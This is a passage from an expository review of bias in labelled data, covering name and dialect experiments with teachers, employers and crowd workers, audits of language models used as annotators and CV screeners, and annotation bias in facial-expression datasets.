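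The first comparison is good evidence that race affected answers to a vague question. The second is weaker evidence that a rubric prevents this. Every teacher used the rubric after already rating the piece once, and the rubric had fewer points and covered only one aspect of the writing. Quinn acknowledges that the difference in scale length may have affected the result. A better test is to assign the rubric at random. *Can Racial Bias in Teachers’ Decisions Be Reduced?* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with 631 French teachers. In the preliminary results, grades did not differ between French and North African names, so there was no overall gap for a rubric to remove.

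### Marking the work and predicting the pupil's future

Several of these researchers also asked teachers about the child's prospects, and the gaps in those answers are more consistent. Teachers in the German experiment recommended the Gymnasium, the school track that leads to university, for 27.4 percent of essays with German names and 22.1 percent of those with Turkish names. Adjusting for the essay and the teacher widened the gap to 11 percentage points. The Dutch teachers graded the essays alike whatever the name, but had lower expectations of children with Turkish and Moroccan names. In Hungary, Keller, Hermann and Dorottya Kisfalusi had 413 teachers mark tests under Roma and non-Roma names, and *Discrimination in track recommendation but not in grading* reports the same pattern.

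AAAS ARISE's *Unconscious Bias in the Classroom* (2020) reports that 390 American mathematics teachers showed no bias when they judged whether an answer was mathematically sound. However, the same teachers were biased against girls and students of colour when they used the answer to rate the student's mathematical ability.

The most elaborate of these studies is a factorial experiment, which varies several characteristics independently at the same time. Gil-Hernández, Pañeda-Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Teacher Bias in Assessments by Student Ascribed Status*, gave 1,717 trainee teachers in Spain one pupil's file and essay each. Seven characteristics each took one of two values, which makes 2⁷ = 128 possible pupils. The four social characteristics were sex, Spanish or Moroccan origin, a father who was a notary or a house painter, and an essay that mentioned either an art museum or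 a reality show. The other three were the quality of the essay, the number of failed subjects, and behaviour. Because all combinations were equally likely, the researchers could estimate the effect of a Moroccan name among pupils with the same range of fathers, essays and school records.

Essay quality mattered most, adding 2.8 points on a ten-point scale. Moroccan names and the art museum each raised the grade by 0.2 points. The father's occupation had no detectable effect. When the trainees judged how likely the pupil was to reach the academic track of upper secondary school, however, pupils with Moroccan names scored 0.19 points lower than pupils with Spanish names. The researchers had not predicted the higher grades for Moroccan names, and suggest that trainees were compensating pupils they saw as disadvantaged.

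The table puts the results on origin and caste side by side, in standard deviations (SD) where possible.

| Experiment | Labellers | Group on the work | Marks for the work | Judgement of prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Linden | 120 teachers, India | Lower castes | 0.03–0.08 SD lower | Not reported |
| Sprietsma | 88 teachers, Germany | Turkish | About 0.1 SD lower | 11 points fewer Gymnasium recommendations |
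| van Ewijk | 113 teachers, Netherlands | Turkish or Moroccan | No gap | Lower |
| Gil-Hernández and colleagues | 1,717 trainees, Spain | Moroccan | About 0.1 SD higher | About 0.1 SD lower |
| Keller and Hermann | 413 teachers, Hungary | Roma | No gap | 0.06–0.09 SD lower |
| *Can Racial Bias in Teachers’ Decisions Be Reduced?* | 631 teachers, France | North African | No gap | Lower |

We would expect this pattern from the regression formula, because it gives the group's average more weight when the measure is less reliable. A careful marker doesn't need the group's average to grade an essay, because the essay is an almost perfect measure of its own quality. But it is a poor measure of where a twelve-year-old will be at sixteen, so someone predicting that has reason to give the average more weight. In the Spanish data, the average effect of the three ability characteristics was 12.7 times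 that of the four social ones for the other outcomes, but only 5.6 times for the long-term prediction. Gil-Hernández and colleagues caution that fixed stereotypes could also explain the lower expectations, and that only the effect of origin differed significantly between the outcomes.

If a label is supposed to record the quality of an essay, different marks for the same essay mean that at least one of the labels is wrong. A lower expectation of a pupil, by contrast, could be accurate on average if pupils of Moroccan origin reach the academic track less often than other pupils with the same record. The experiments can't show whether it is, because the pupils are fictitious and there are no outcomes to compare with the predictions. Checking this in a real school would also be difficult, because a low recommendation can help to bring about the outcome it predicts.

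### Job applications

Researchers who study hiring use the same method. They send employers fictitious CVs of equal quality, assign names at random and count the replies. The employers are filling real vacancies and don't know they are in a study, so their responses are the kind of decision a company might store and later use as training labels.

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 CVs under names such as Emily and Greg or Lakisha and Jamal. CVs with distinctively white names received about 50 percent more calls for interview than those with distinctively Black names. Changing the name from white to Black therefore removed about a third of the positive labels, a far larger proportion than in the classroom experiments. Better CVs also raised the number of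 calls more for white names than for Black ones. A model trained on such decisions, with access to the names or good proxies for them, could learn to give less weight to experience and qualifications for Black applicants.

Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger experiment in 2022, with more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American employers. Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, but companies differed widely. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies Black applicants lost. The average is therefore a poor guide to how biased the labels are for anyone who builds a model from a single company's records.

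### Telling annotators about a writer's dialect

The meaning of a text can depend on the writer's group. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues studied this using tweets in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders take for insults are ordinary or friendly. They kept the tweets the same and randomly varied what annotators saw with them. Some annotators saw only the tweet, while others also saw that the dialect was probably African American English or read instructions to consider the writer's likely race. Annotators who knew about the dialect were less likely to call the same tweets offensive.

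As in the CV experiments, researchers randomly varied what labellers knew about the group, but here the information helped the group. Dialect helps a reader understand a tweet, so hiding it can cause errors, whereas hiding a Turkish name on a child's essay can only remove bias from the grade because the name is irrelevant to how well the essay is written. These errors matter for machine learning because developers train filters on such labels. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that Perspective, a public tool for detecting toxic comments, is more likely to give high toxicity scores to comments in African American English than to other comments.

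### Testing one labeller at a time

These experiments compare averages across many labellers. A company that buys labels from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, may want to know which individual workers respond to a person's group. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to find out in *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries*. They described the procedure and planned to test it, but presented no data.

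In their example, workers read files on convicted people and rate the likelihood of a new crime within two years, from 1 to 5. For n of the files, Q, the company prepares a counterfactual query, CQ, which is the same file with the race changed. It mixes these in with the rest of the work. A worker's bias score is the average absolute difference between the two ratings:

(1/n) × Σ |Label(Qᵢ) − Label(CQᵢ)|

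The procedure fails if workers recognise a file and realise what the company is testing. Ghai and colleagues therefore suggest placing the two versions far apart and disguising the second. In the example, Melvin Stewart, a 44-year-old Black man charged with burglary who has three prior convictions, returns as William Mulligan, a 43-year-old white man with the same record. The company doesn't need to know the right answer to any query, so the method could work for subjective tasks that have no right answer.

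The formula counts inconsistency as bias, a weakness the proposal does not address. A worker might ignore race but choose randomly between 3 and 4 for every rating. The two ratings would then differ by one point in half of the pairs, giving a score of 0.5. A consistent worker who adds a point for Black people in every second file gets the same score. Keeping the sign of each difference would distinguish the two workers, since the first worker's differences average zero. The company could also repeat some files with the race unchanged, to see how often a worker rates the same file differently.

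Either way, it would need many pairs. For a worker as inconsistent as the coin-tosser, a bias of 0.2 points would take about 50 pairs to reach two standard errors. The score also measures how much workers rely on race, not whether their predictions are wrong.

### The labeller's own group

So far "group" has meant the group of the person whose work or record is labelled, but labellers belong to groups too, and these can differ in how readily they give a positive label. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, compared the labels that different groups of annotators gave to the same Wikipedia comments. Native English speakers labelled 16.9 percent of the comments toxic, and non-native speakers 11.8 percent. Women labelled 16.4 percent toxic, and men 12.1 percent.

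A difference between labellers does not by itself create a conditional label gap between the groups they label. If native and non-native speakers each label a random half of the comments by every group, their different standards affect all groups equally. But if native speakers labelled all the comments by group a and non-native speakers all those by group b, similar comments would be labelled toxic about five percentage points more often in group a, even though no labeller treated the groups differently. An auditor can't detect this if the dataset doesn't record who labelled each comment.

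Goyal and colleagues recruited three sets of American annotators: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. Five annotators from each set rated each of 25,500 news comments, two-thirds of which the researchers had chosen because they mentioned one of the two identities. Average differences between the sets were small. The odds that annotators in the third set would call a comment toxic were about 4 percent lower than for LGBTQ annotators, and not significantly different from the odds for African Americans. The sets disagreed more on individual comments. For about 12 percent of comments, the average ratings of African American annotators and the third set were at least one point apart on a four-point scale, and the same was true of LGBTQ annotators and the third set. Some of these gaps must be due to chance, since each average came from only five ratings. But 71 percent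 of the comments with these gaps mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those where the averages were equal.

To test whether people favour their own group, researchers need to know which groups the annotator and the target belong to. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analysed about 136,000 labels on social media posts, with information on both annotators and targets. For each of 29 characteristics, such as being Black or being Muslim, they compared annotators who shared the target's characteristic with other annotators of the same posts. The labels differed significantly for 16 characteristics. Annotators who shared the characteristic were more inclined to see hate for ten of these and less inclined for six. Most differences were mild. The study did not randomise the posts, so it can show that annotators disagree about an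 insult to Muslims, but not whether they would have judged the same insult differently if it had targeted Christians.

Grading experiments do randomise the pupil's group, and their results also conflict. In the American study, white teachers placed the Connor version at or above grade level about eight percentage points more often than the Dashawn version, while teachers of colour showed no such gap. In India, the penalty on lower-caste names came from lower-caste teachers, and Hanna and Linden found no sign that upper-caste teachers discriminated. They mention that lower-caste teachers may have internalised a belief that castes differ in ability. Experimenters cannot randomise a teacher's caste or race, so other differences between the teachers could explain these patterns. Still, the results give little support to the idea that hiring labellers from the disadvantaged group will reliably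 remove the bias against it.

### From experiments to real labels

Names can signal more than the researcher intends. A reader may infer from the name Dashawn that the writer's family is poor as well as Black, and mark the piece down for either reason. Hanna and Linden printed the caste on the cover, but a lower caste can suggest poverty too. Gil-Hernández and colleagues dealt with the problem most directly in their Spanish experiment, by varying the father's occupation separately from the name. They also put the notary's surname in his firm's email address, so that readers would not assume that a Moroccan father held a junior position. Separating class from race is necessary for a psychologist who wants to isolate the effect of race, but less pressing for an auditor of training data, since real files contain the same names with the same associations.

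Labellers may also guess the experiment's purpose and try to look fair. Researchers have to make the group noticeable without arousing suspicion, and van Ewijk notes that some earlier experiments failed because teachers overlooked the names. Sprietsma told teachers the study was about what determines grades. In Spain, more than 80 percent of trainees correctly recalled any given characteristic of the pupil afterwards, so most had probably noticed the names. The higher grades for Moroccan names could therefore reflect sympathy, as the researchers suggest, or a wish to appear unprejudiced. CV experiments largely avoid this problem because employers don't know anyone is observing them.

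The people who take part in these experiments are not typical. Sprietsma invited about 3,500 schools and recruited 88 teachers. She considered them more motivated than their colleagues, so she expected bias among teachers in general to be larger. About 7 percent of the students invited in Spain responded. Participants also judge strangers from a page or two, whereas teachers grading their own pupils know them and have less need to rely on group averages.

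The mix of names in a batch can also change the result. In Germany the penalty for Turkish names was 0.22 points when three of the ten essays had such names, but only about 0.03 when five did. In Hungary, teachers who saw mostly Roma names showed no gap in their recommendations, but only because they recommended lower tracks for the non-Roma pupils too. Keller and Hermann suggest that the names made teachers think of a segregated school. Group may therefore have influenced the labels even when a batch shows no gap. Schools differ in their mix of pupils, so the gap may differ from school to school even if teachers everywhere respond to names in the same way.

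Grades from real classrooms do not always match the experiments. In *Discrimination in Grading?*, Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme (2026) compared German teachers' ratings with anonymously marked tests and found that minority pupils were closer to other pupils in the teachers' ratings than on the tests. Sprietsma's essay experiment would suggest the opposite.

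## The same experiments with language models as labellers

A teacher cannot mark the same essay twice as if for the first time, so the experiments with human labellers mostly compared averages across people. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, retains nothing between requests, so an experimenter can send it the same text under two names and get both L(x, a) and L(x, b) from one labeller.

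Researchers and companies increasingly use language models to label texts for sentiment, political opinion or toxicity, and to screen job applications. They then use the labels as training data for other systems or as measurements in research. Human labelling is slow and expensive, and Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) note in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* that demand for labelled data has far outgrown what human labellers can supply. A model that labels a whole dataset applies any bias it has to every row, whereas the biases of human labellers vary from person to person.

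Using several models may not solve this. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models choose between pairs of fictitious job applicants. They found that 17.3 percent of applicants lost more often than they won in at least nine of the ten models. The figure was 20.1 percent for older applicants and 14.5 percent for younger ones.

Some studies change the identity of the labeller instead. Hasan and Sarkar's team told 17 models to adopt an identity, such as a woman, a man or a Hindu, while labelling Bengali hate speech, and found that the labels could shift with the identity. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, found that such personas often did not bring a model's labels for sexist tweets closer to human ones. The experiments below change the person the model judges.

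### Names and dialect across 19 models

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. The first of two experiments used 211 short self-introductions and changed only the first name. In a typical one, the speaker gives a name and says, "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The model answered yes or no to one of 39 questions, such as whether the person was more likely than not to be intelligent, lazy or hireable. The experiment used 40 names each for Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people, and collected about four million answers.

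Most gaps between minority and white names were small. Models labelled people with Black names "self-disciplined" less often than people with white names, with an average gap of −0.060, or six fewer positive labels per hundred texts. The gap was about −0.03 for each of the other three groups. Black names raised the rate of "aggressive" by 0.012. Asian names raised the rate of "intelligent" by 0.043 but lowered the rate of "confident" by 0.036.

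The effect on hireability was in the opposite direction. Arab names raised it by 0.076 and Black names by 0.031, and both gaps were positive in all 19 models. Asian names raised it by 0.030, while Hispanic names made no difference on average.

Few of these effects are clear in individual models. Törnberg ran 2,964 tests, one for each combination of model, question and minority group, and 116 (4 percent) were significant after correction for the number of tests. The effect of Arab names on hireability was significant in 12 models, and the effect of Black names on self-discipline was significant in seven, but no model showed a significant effect of Black names on hireability.

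The case for the smaller effects therefore rests on agreement between models. If each model's gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, 19 independent models would all have gaps in the same direction about once in 262,000 trials. But the models are not independent, because their training data overlap and they were all given the same texts and names. An oddity in the names could therefore shift all the gaps in the same direction. The list of Arab names, for example, includes Alain, Arlene and Rajesh.

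The introductions also contain almost no evidence about whether someone is disciplined or hireable. Under the regression formula, a labeller with so little evidence has reason to rely more on group averages, so the gaps might be smaller for a full CV.

In the second experiment, Törnberg compared texts in Standard American English with versions in African American Vernacular English (AAVE, also called African American English). The texts were 15 introductions and 20 messages expressing frustration or confrontation. The gaps were much larger than those for names.

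| Label | Average gap, Black names | Models with a significant gap | Average gap, AAVE | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.009 | 1 | −0.774 | 19 |
| Educated speaker | −0.020 | 1 | −0.688 | 19 |
| Hireable | +0.031 | 0 | −0.305 | 14 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.060 | 7 | −0.148 | 9 |

AAVE also raised the rate of the label "toxic" by 0.091 and of "angry" by 0.153. The most extreme model, Llama 4 Maverick, labelled 81 percent of the standard introductions hireable but only 54 percent of the AAVE ones. That is about a third fewer positive labels, roughly the same proportion by which Black names reduced callbacks in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with employers. The model also labelled 22 percent of the AAVE speakers, but none of the standard speakers, as likely to have been in prison.

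### Is a text in another dialect the same text?

Changing the dialect of a text keeps its content but alters the wording throughout, whereas changing a name leaves the rest of x untouched. The gap in labels between dialects therefore combines a response to the speaker's group with a response to the wording. Whether the response to the wording is an error depends on what the label should record. For example, a company checking whether its letters follow the conventions of formal written English has reason to label "ain't" differently from "isn't".

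Törnberg argues that there is no linguistic basis for rating AAVE as less professional or less educated, because it has consistent grammatical rules of its own. This is a good reason not to treat the dialect as careless English. But a dataset's users may still disagree about whether "professional tone" means competent language or language that follows a particular convention.

The results help to separate the two responses. The largest gaps were on questions about how the person speaks. The gap on whether the speaker had attended university was only −0.061, less than a tenth of the gap for "educated speaker". If the models had simply inferred that AAVE speakers had less schooling, the two gaps should have been closer, so much of the larger gap probably reflects wording. That explanation works less well for self-discipline, since the speakers describe the same habits in both versions. Hireability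 is in between, because only some jobs require formal English.

Formality can affect labels even when dialect isn't being tested. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found that two models approved loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the tone was formal. A dialect experiment would therefore benefit from a third version of each text, in informal Standard English, as a control. The difference between the labels for that version and the AAVE version would better estimate the response to the dialect itself.

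How researchers write the dialect also matters. Törnberg started from standard texts and applied nine documented features wherever the grammar allowed, including multiple negation and the omission of "is". A speaker might use fewer of them at once, so the result could be a caricature that exaggerates the gap. For *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) also wrote their own dialect prompts. They acknowledge that native speakers would be the gold standard, but argue that letting people write freely would introduce other differences between the versions.

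*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reduces this problem by keeping only pairs that annotators found natural. It still found that six models were more likely to continue a text written in the dialect in Standard English than in the dialect itself. Multiple negation, as in "ain't nobody", was among the strongest triggers.

Presenting texts in both dialects together can also enlarge the gap. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate existing pairs of tweets, first separately and then together, and found more bias when the two versions were rated together. Törnberg gave models ten texts at a time, drawn at random from both dialects. The contrast may have led the models to rate the AAVE texts as less professional than if each had been presented alone.

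Nevertheless, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) had already found an effect in the same direction with different materials. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. Models trained with human feedback associated African Americans with words such as "brilliant" when the researchers named the race, but with words such as "lazy" when only the dialect signalled it.

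### Audits of CV screening

Törnberg's finding on hireability is the reverse of the usual result with human employers, and most recent CV audits of language models found a difference in the same direction as Törnberg's. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles and asked whether to call the applicant for a first interview. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a white name.

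GPT-3.5, released in 2023, gave the two names different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the white name in 953 of these and only the Black name in 443, so its acceptance rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for white names ((953 − 443) / 24,024). None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven significantly favoured Black names after correction for the number of models, by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points. The later models also tended to favour women.

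The audit includes four models from 2026, all newer than those in Törnberg's study. Three favoured Black names, by 0.67 to 1.60 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. These results are strong evidence about the models tested, but weaker evidence of a change between generations, because the older generation consists of a single model.

Arcuschin and Chanin's team used a more open-ended search. A language model proposed attributes that might affect decisions, then rewrote applications for jobs, loans and university places to add or remove each one. The researchers counted an attribute only if it changed decisions and the tested model rarely gave it as a reason. All 22 gender effects favoured women, and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Most of these effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points.

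Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, stated each applicant's group instead of using names. Across 20 models trained to follow instructions, Black candidates were 8 percent more likely to win a comparison than otherwise identical white candidates, and women were 13 percent more likely to win than men. Disabled candidates were 6 percent less likely to win than candidates without a disability.

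*AgentFairBench* (2026) tested models that take actions as well as answer questions. Only 4 of its 34 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. White men's names received the lowest scores in all four, but the paper describes this as the finding that a replication is most likely to overturn.

The agreement has limits. An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 CVs, and it gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with and without names and found that adding a name lowered the scores from some models and raised the scores from others. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) found that small models gave non-white candidates lower scores when the job advertisement used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" than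 when it used inclusive language.

The same model can favour women on one label and men on another. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini called women for interview 1.85 points more often than men. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested it and four other models on salary estimates, and all five gave higher estimates for men, by an average of $899 for GPT-4o-mini. Part of the gap came from wording, since the men's CVs used adjectives such as "decisive" and the women's used ones such as "empathetic". When the CVs differed only in name, title and pronouns, men's estimates were still higher in three of four models if the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one if it described a senior expert.

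Other audits found no reliable gap between groups. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports 36 preplanned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, none of which remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Asking models to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the applicants' group did.

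Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models on descriptions of patients in pain. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their main study was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Their estimates rule out sizeable differences in how severe the models judged the pain to be, but are less precise for decisions about opioids. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's group. For the same white male patients, the share of responses that chose the higher opioid dose ranged from 6 to 93 percent across models.

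These audits also have to allow for chance. Young and Matthews cite a test in which a model changed its decision in 8.7 percent of cases when researchers repeated an identical request. As with inconsistent crowd workers, differences between paired labels are evidence of bias only if they occur more often in one direction than the other, as they did for GPT-3.5 (953 pairs against 443).

### Did training correct only the most visible bias?

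Törnberg suggests that *post-training* may explain the contrast between names and dialect. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. An auditor can easily notice that "Lakisha" gets a lower hiring score than "Emily". It is harder to notice that a model penalises a dialect or associates a name with poor self-discipline. Post-training may therefore have reversed the more noticeable bias and left the others in place, which is called the *overcorrection hypothesis*. Törnberg presents it as a conjecture and did not test base models.

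Hofmann and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback were positive about a race when it was named but negative about its dialect, which fits the hypothesis. Haq and Saldías's results also fit it. In the two models they studied, stating that the user was Black increased refusals, while writing the request in AAVE reduced them almost to zero. They concluded that safety training reacts to explicit words. However, refusing a request is different from labelling a person, and their dialect prompts also differed from the standard ones in tone.

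In Törnberg's own figures, the reversal was more than twice as large for Arab names as for Black names, and there was none for Hispanic names. These figures fit less well with the idea that developers concentrated on the contrast between Lakisha and Emily, because we would then expect the largest reversal for Black names.

A more direct test compares each model before and after post-training. Wang and colleagues did this for ten pairs and found that post-training increased the advantage of Black candidates by 413 percent and that of women by 396 percent. But the base models, which already slightly favoured Black candidates, chose almost at random, and post-training also increased the weight on qualifications such as education and experience by 235 to 352 percent. If post-training only made choices less random, every weight in the analysis, including those on race and gender, would grow by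 the same percentage. Most of the increase for Black candidates could therefore reflect more consistent choices, and only the remainder is evidence that post-training specifically favoured them.

The same calculation changes the result for disability. The penalty became about 2.5 times as large, but the weight on qualifications grew by a larger factor, so the penalty shrank relative to it. Wang and colleagues connect the worse treatment of disabled candidates to the training data. In the safety examples used to train one model, Olmo 3, texts arguing for disabled people's equality were 40 percent less common than texts arguing for racial equality. This is consistent with training that corrects the biases its examples mention, but the comparison covers only three groups, which may differ in other ways.

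Bone and colleagues also compared ten pairs using names instead of stated race. On average, post-training made models slightly more favourable to Black applicants, but two models accounted for nearly all of the change. The penalty for Black names fell from 7.1 percentage points to 0.2 in Gemma 3, and a 6.5-point penalty became a 1.0-point advantage in Granite 4. Without these two, the average change was close to zero. Post-training seems to have brought two models close to equality, with little sign of overcorrection in the rest. The penalty for older applicants, whom the models could identify by graduation year, grew by 3.6 points on average and increased in eight of the ten models. This shows that a bias can grow in training even when it involves a well-known ground of discrimination and is easy to audit.

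The contrast between names and dialect has other possible explanations. Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found that different signals of the same group changed models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped. Names and dialect could therefore produce different gaps without any corrective training. A model may also treat minority status as a merit. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes gave "adds diversity value" as a reason to admit a student. If training had taught models to be careful only when someone states a patient's race, they should have shown a bias with names that they did not show with explicit labels. Young and Matthews tested this prediction for pain care and found no such pattern.

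None of these published audits compares names and dialect on several labels before and after post-training. The hypothesis predicts that post-training would raise hireability for minority names but leave the gaps in self-discipline and the dialect gaps roughly unchanged. Base models answer more randomly, so researchers would have to allow for that, for instance by comparing each gap with the effect of a qualification. The comparison would still not show which part of post-training was responsible. To find out, researchers could retrain a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3, without the examples about race and see whether the advantage for minority names disappears.

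## Existing labels compared with an independent measure

Most training data consist of labels that people gave in the past. The people labelled were not randomly assigned to groups, and researchers can't rerun the judgements with the names changed. Sometimes, though, researchers can find a second measure of the same quality that the labeller didn't help produce, such as a test marked by examiners who don't know the students. They match people on that measure and see whether the labels still differ between groups. These studies use real labels, many of which affected someone's schooling. But two people with equal test scores may not be equally able, and allowing for this has shrunk some of the gaps between groups and reversed others.

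### What a gap at equal scores can contain

Suppose a teacher's grade rises by w points for each extra point of a pupil's ability, and the teacher adds k points for members of group b. A negative k is a penalty. An independent test has reliability r in both groups and understates the ability of group b's members by t points on average. The regression formula for expected ability then gives the average grade in group b minus the average grade in group a, among pupils with the same test score:

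k + w × [r × t − (1 − r) × (mean ability of a − mean ability of b)]

Only k is a bias in the grades. In the earlier example, with a reliability of 0.8 and average abilities of 60 and 50, a fair test leaves a gap of 2 points against group b even if the teacher grades ability exactly (w is 1 and k is 0). If the test understates group b's ability by 2.5 points, this cancels the gap. A teacher who took 2 points off every pupil in group b would then produce the same 2-point gap with the unfair test as the exact teacher does with the fair test.

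Grades can also reflect qualities that the test doesn't measure, such as diligence with homework. If the groups differ in those, the gap changes again.

### Smiles on men's and women's faces

Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, applied this design to collections of photographs that developers use to train emotion-recognition software. Annotators had labelled each face "happy", "angry" and so on. For the independent measure, Chen and Joo used *action units*, a standard way of describing expressions by the muscles that move. A happy expression combines raised cheeks and narrowed eyes with lip corners pulled up. They call the labels unbiased if gender makes no difference among faces with the same movements:

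P(happy | cheeks, lips, man) = P(happy | cheeks, lips, woman)

The conditional label gap is zero when x consists of the muscle movements. A program called OpenFace detected the movements, and another program estimated gender in collections that did not record it.

The table gives the percentage of faces labelled happy in two collections from the web, ExpW and the manually labelled part of AffectNet.

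| Movements detected | ExpW, men | ExpW, women | AffectNet, men | AffectNet, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 17.6 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| Cheeks only | 24.6 | 28.5 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Lips only | 66.3 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 72.5 |
| Both | 80.1 | 87.0 | 77.8 | 86.0 |

A third web collection, RAF-DB, shows a gap of 9.7 points when both movements are present, although about 40 people labelled each photograph. A model trained on AffectNet's manual labels labelled about 540,000 more of its images, and these labels also favour women. Among faces with neither movement, the gap is 8.5 points in the model's labels and 3.9 in the manual ones.

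Chen and Joo found no significant gap in two collections of laboratory photographs, KDEF and CFD. They suggest this is because experts vet such images carefully, whereas untrained annotators label web images. But the collections are small, with only 980 and 1,207 photographs respectively. Among CFD faces with only the lip movement, women were labelled happy 10.4 points more often than men. This gap is close to the 10.7 points in ExpW, but the sample was too small for it to be significant. Among KDEF faces with both movements, men were labelled happy 6.7 points more often than women, which was also not significant. The laboratory results are therefore compatible with no bias or with substantial bias.

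### Does equal accuracy rule out chance error?

OpenFace makes mistakes, so Chen and Joo checked it against 24,600 images from another collection, EmotioNet, in which experts had coded the movements. It detected the lip movement correctly in 88.7 percent of men's images and 88.5 percent of women's, and the cheek movement in 85.9 percent of men's and 86.0 percent of women's. They concluded that its errors were unrelated to gender and that any remaining gap must come from the annotators.

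That conclusion doesn't follow, because equally large random errors still leave a gap if the groups have different averages. When smiles are more common among the women in a collection, a woman the software marks as smiling is more likely to actually be smiling than a man it marks the same way. Annotators who see the whole photograph will then correctly label a larger share of these women than of these men happy.

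Chen and Joo's figures suggest that the women in EmotioNet did smile more. Besides accuracy, they report the F1 score, a common measure of detection performance. It equals 2c / (2c + errors), where c is the share of all images in which the software correctly detected the movement and "errors" is the share it got wrong. For the lip movement, the F1 score was 0.830 for men and 0.866 for women. Solving for c shows that the software correctly detected the movement in 28 percent of the men's images and 37 percent of the women's.

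We can use these figures to estimate the gap that fair annotators would produce. If missed smiles and false alarms are equally common within each sex, 83.0 percent of the men and 86.6 percent of the women marked as smiling were actually smiling. Annotators who labelled a face happy exactly when the lip corners were raised would then produce a gap of 3.6 points. The actual gap among faces with the lip movement, regardless of cheek movement, was about 9 points in ExpW and 8 in AffectNet, so chance error of this kind could account for about two-fifths of it. This estimate is rough because error rates may differ in other collections and the software's yes-or-no output does not record how broad a smile is.

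The contrast between web and laboratory photographs also can't show whether biased annotators or chance error in the software caused the gap, because both explanations predict a gap on the web and none in KDEF, the laboratory set. In KDEF, each of 70 people posed seven expressions twice, so exactly one photograph in seven shows a happy expression for each sex. With equal base rates, chance error should leave no gap.

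Chen and Joo cite other evidence that at least some of the bias is real. In psychological research, observers rated women's faces as happier than men's when the smiles were equally intense. Experts could check for bias directly by coding the muscle movements in a sample of ExpW by hand and seeing how much of the gap remains.

The results on anger need more caution. In the web collections, annotators labelled men angry more often than women with the same facial movement, but Chen and Joo could match on only one movement at a time. OpenFace was right about brow lowering for 85.4 percent of men and 92.8 percent of women. Chen and Joo equalised these figures by choosing a different detection threshold for each sex, which reduced accuracy for women to 85.5 percent. If the new errors were mostly false alarms, many women marked as lowering their brows were not doing so, and annotators would have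 been right not to call them angry. Two other movements involved in anger could not be checked because EmotioNet does not code them.

Chen and Joo also found that annotators tended to label younger people happy more often than older people with the same movements. They found no consistent pattern by race, though most of the collections contain mainly white faces.

### What a classifier learned from the labels

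Chen and Joo trained a classifier on ExpW and tested it on CFD to see whether the gap carries over into predictions. They removed some test photographs so that the same share of men and women, 36.3 percent, had a happy expression. The classifier classified 39.2 percent of the women and 33.4 percent of the men as happy, a gap of 5.7 percentage points.

Within each combination of muscle movements, they then changed the training labels of randomly chosen men from unhappy to happy, and of randomly chosen women from happy to unhappy, until both sexes had the same proportion of happy labels. A classifier trained on the new labels classified 36.6 percent of women and 36.0 percent of men as happy, which reduced the gap to 0.5 points.

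However, the two classifiers differed in their training images as well as their labels. The first learned from the raw collection, and the second from a subset with 3,000 images for each combination of movements and gender. If women smile more in the raw collection, a classifier can learn to treat a woman's face as a sign of happiness even when every label is correct. Balancing the images also removes that association. Training on balanced images with the original labels would separate the two effects. Chen and Joo came closer to this in an experiment on anger, where they balanced the training images and an ordinary classifier still showed a gap of 6.4 points.

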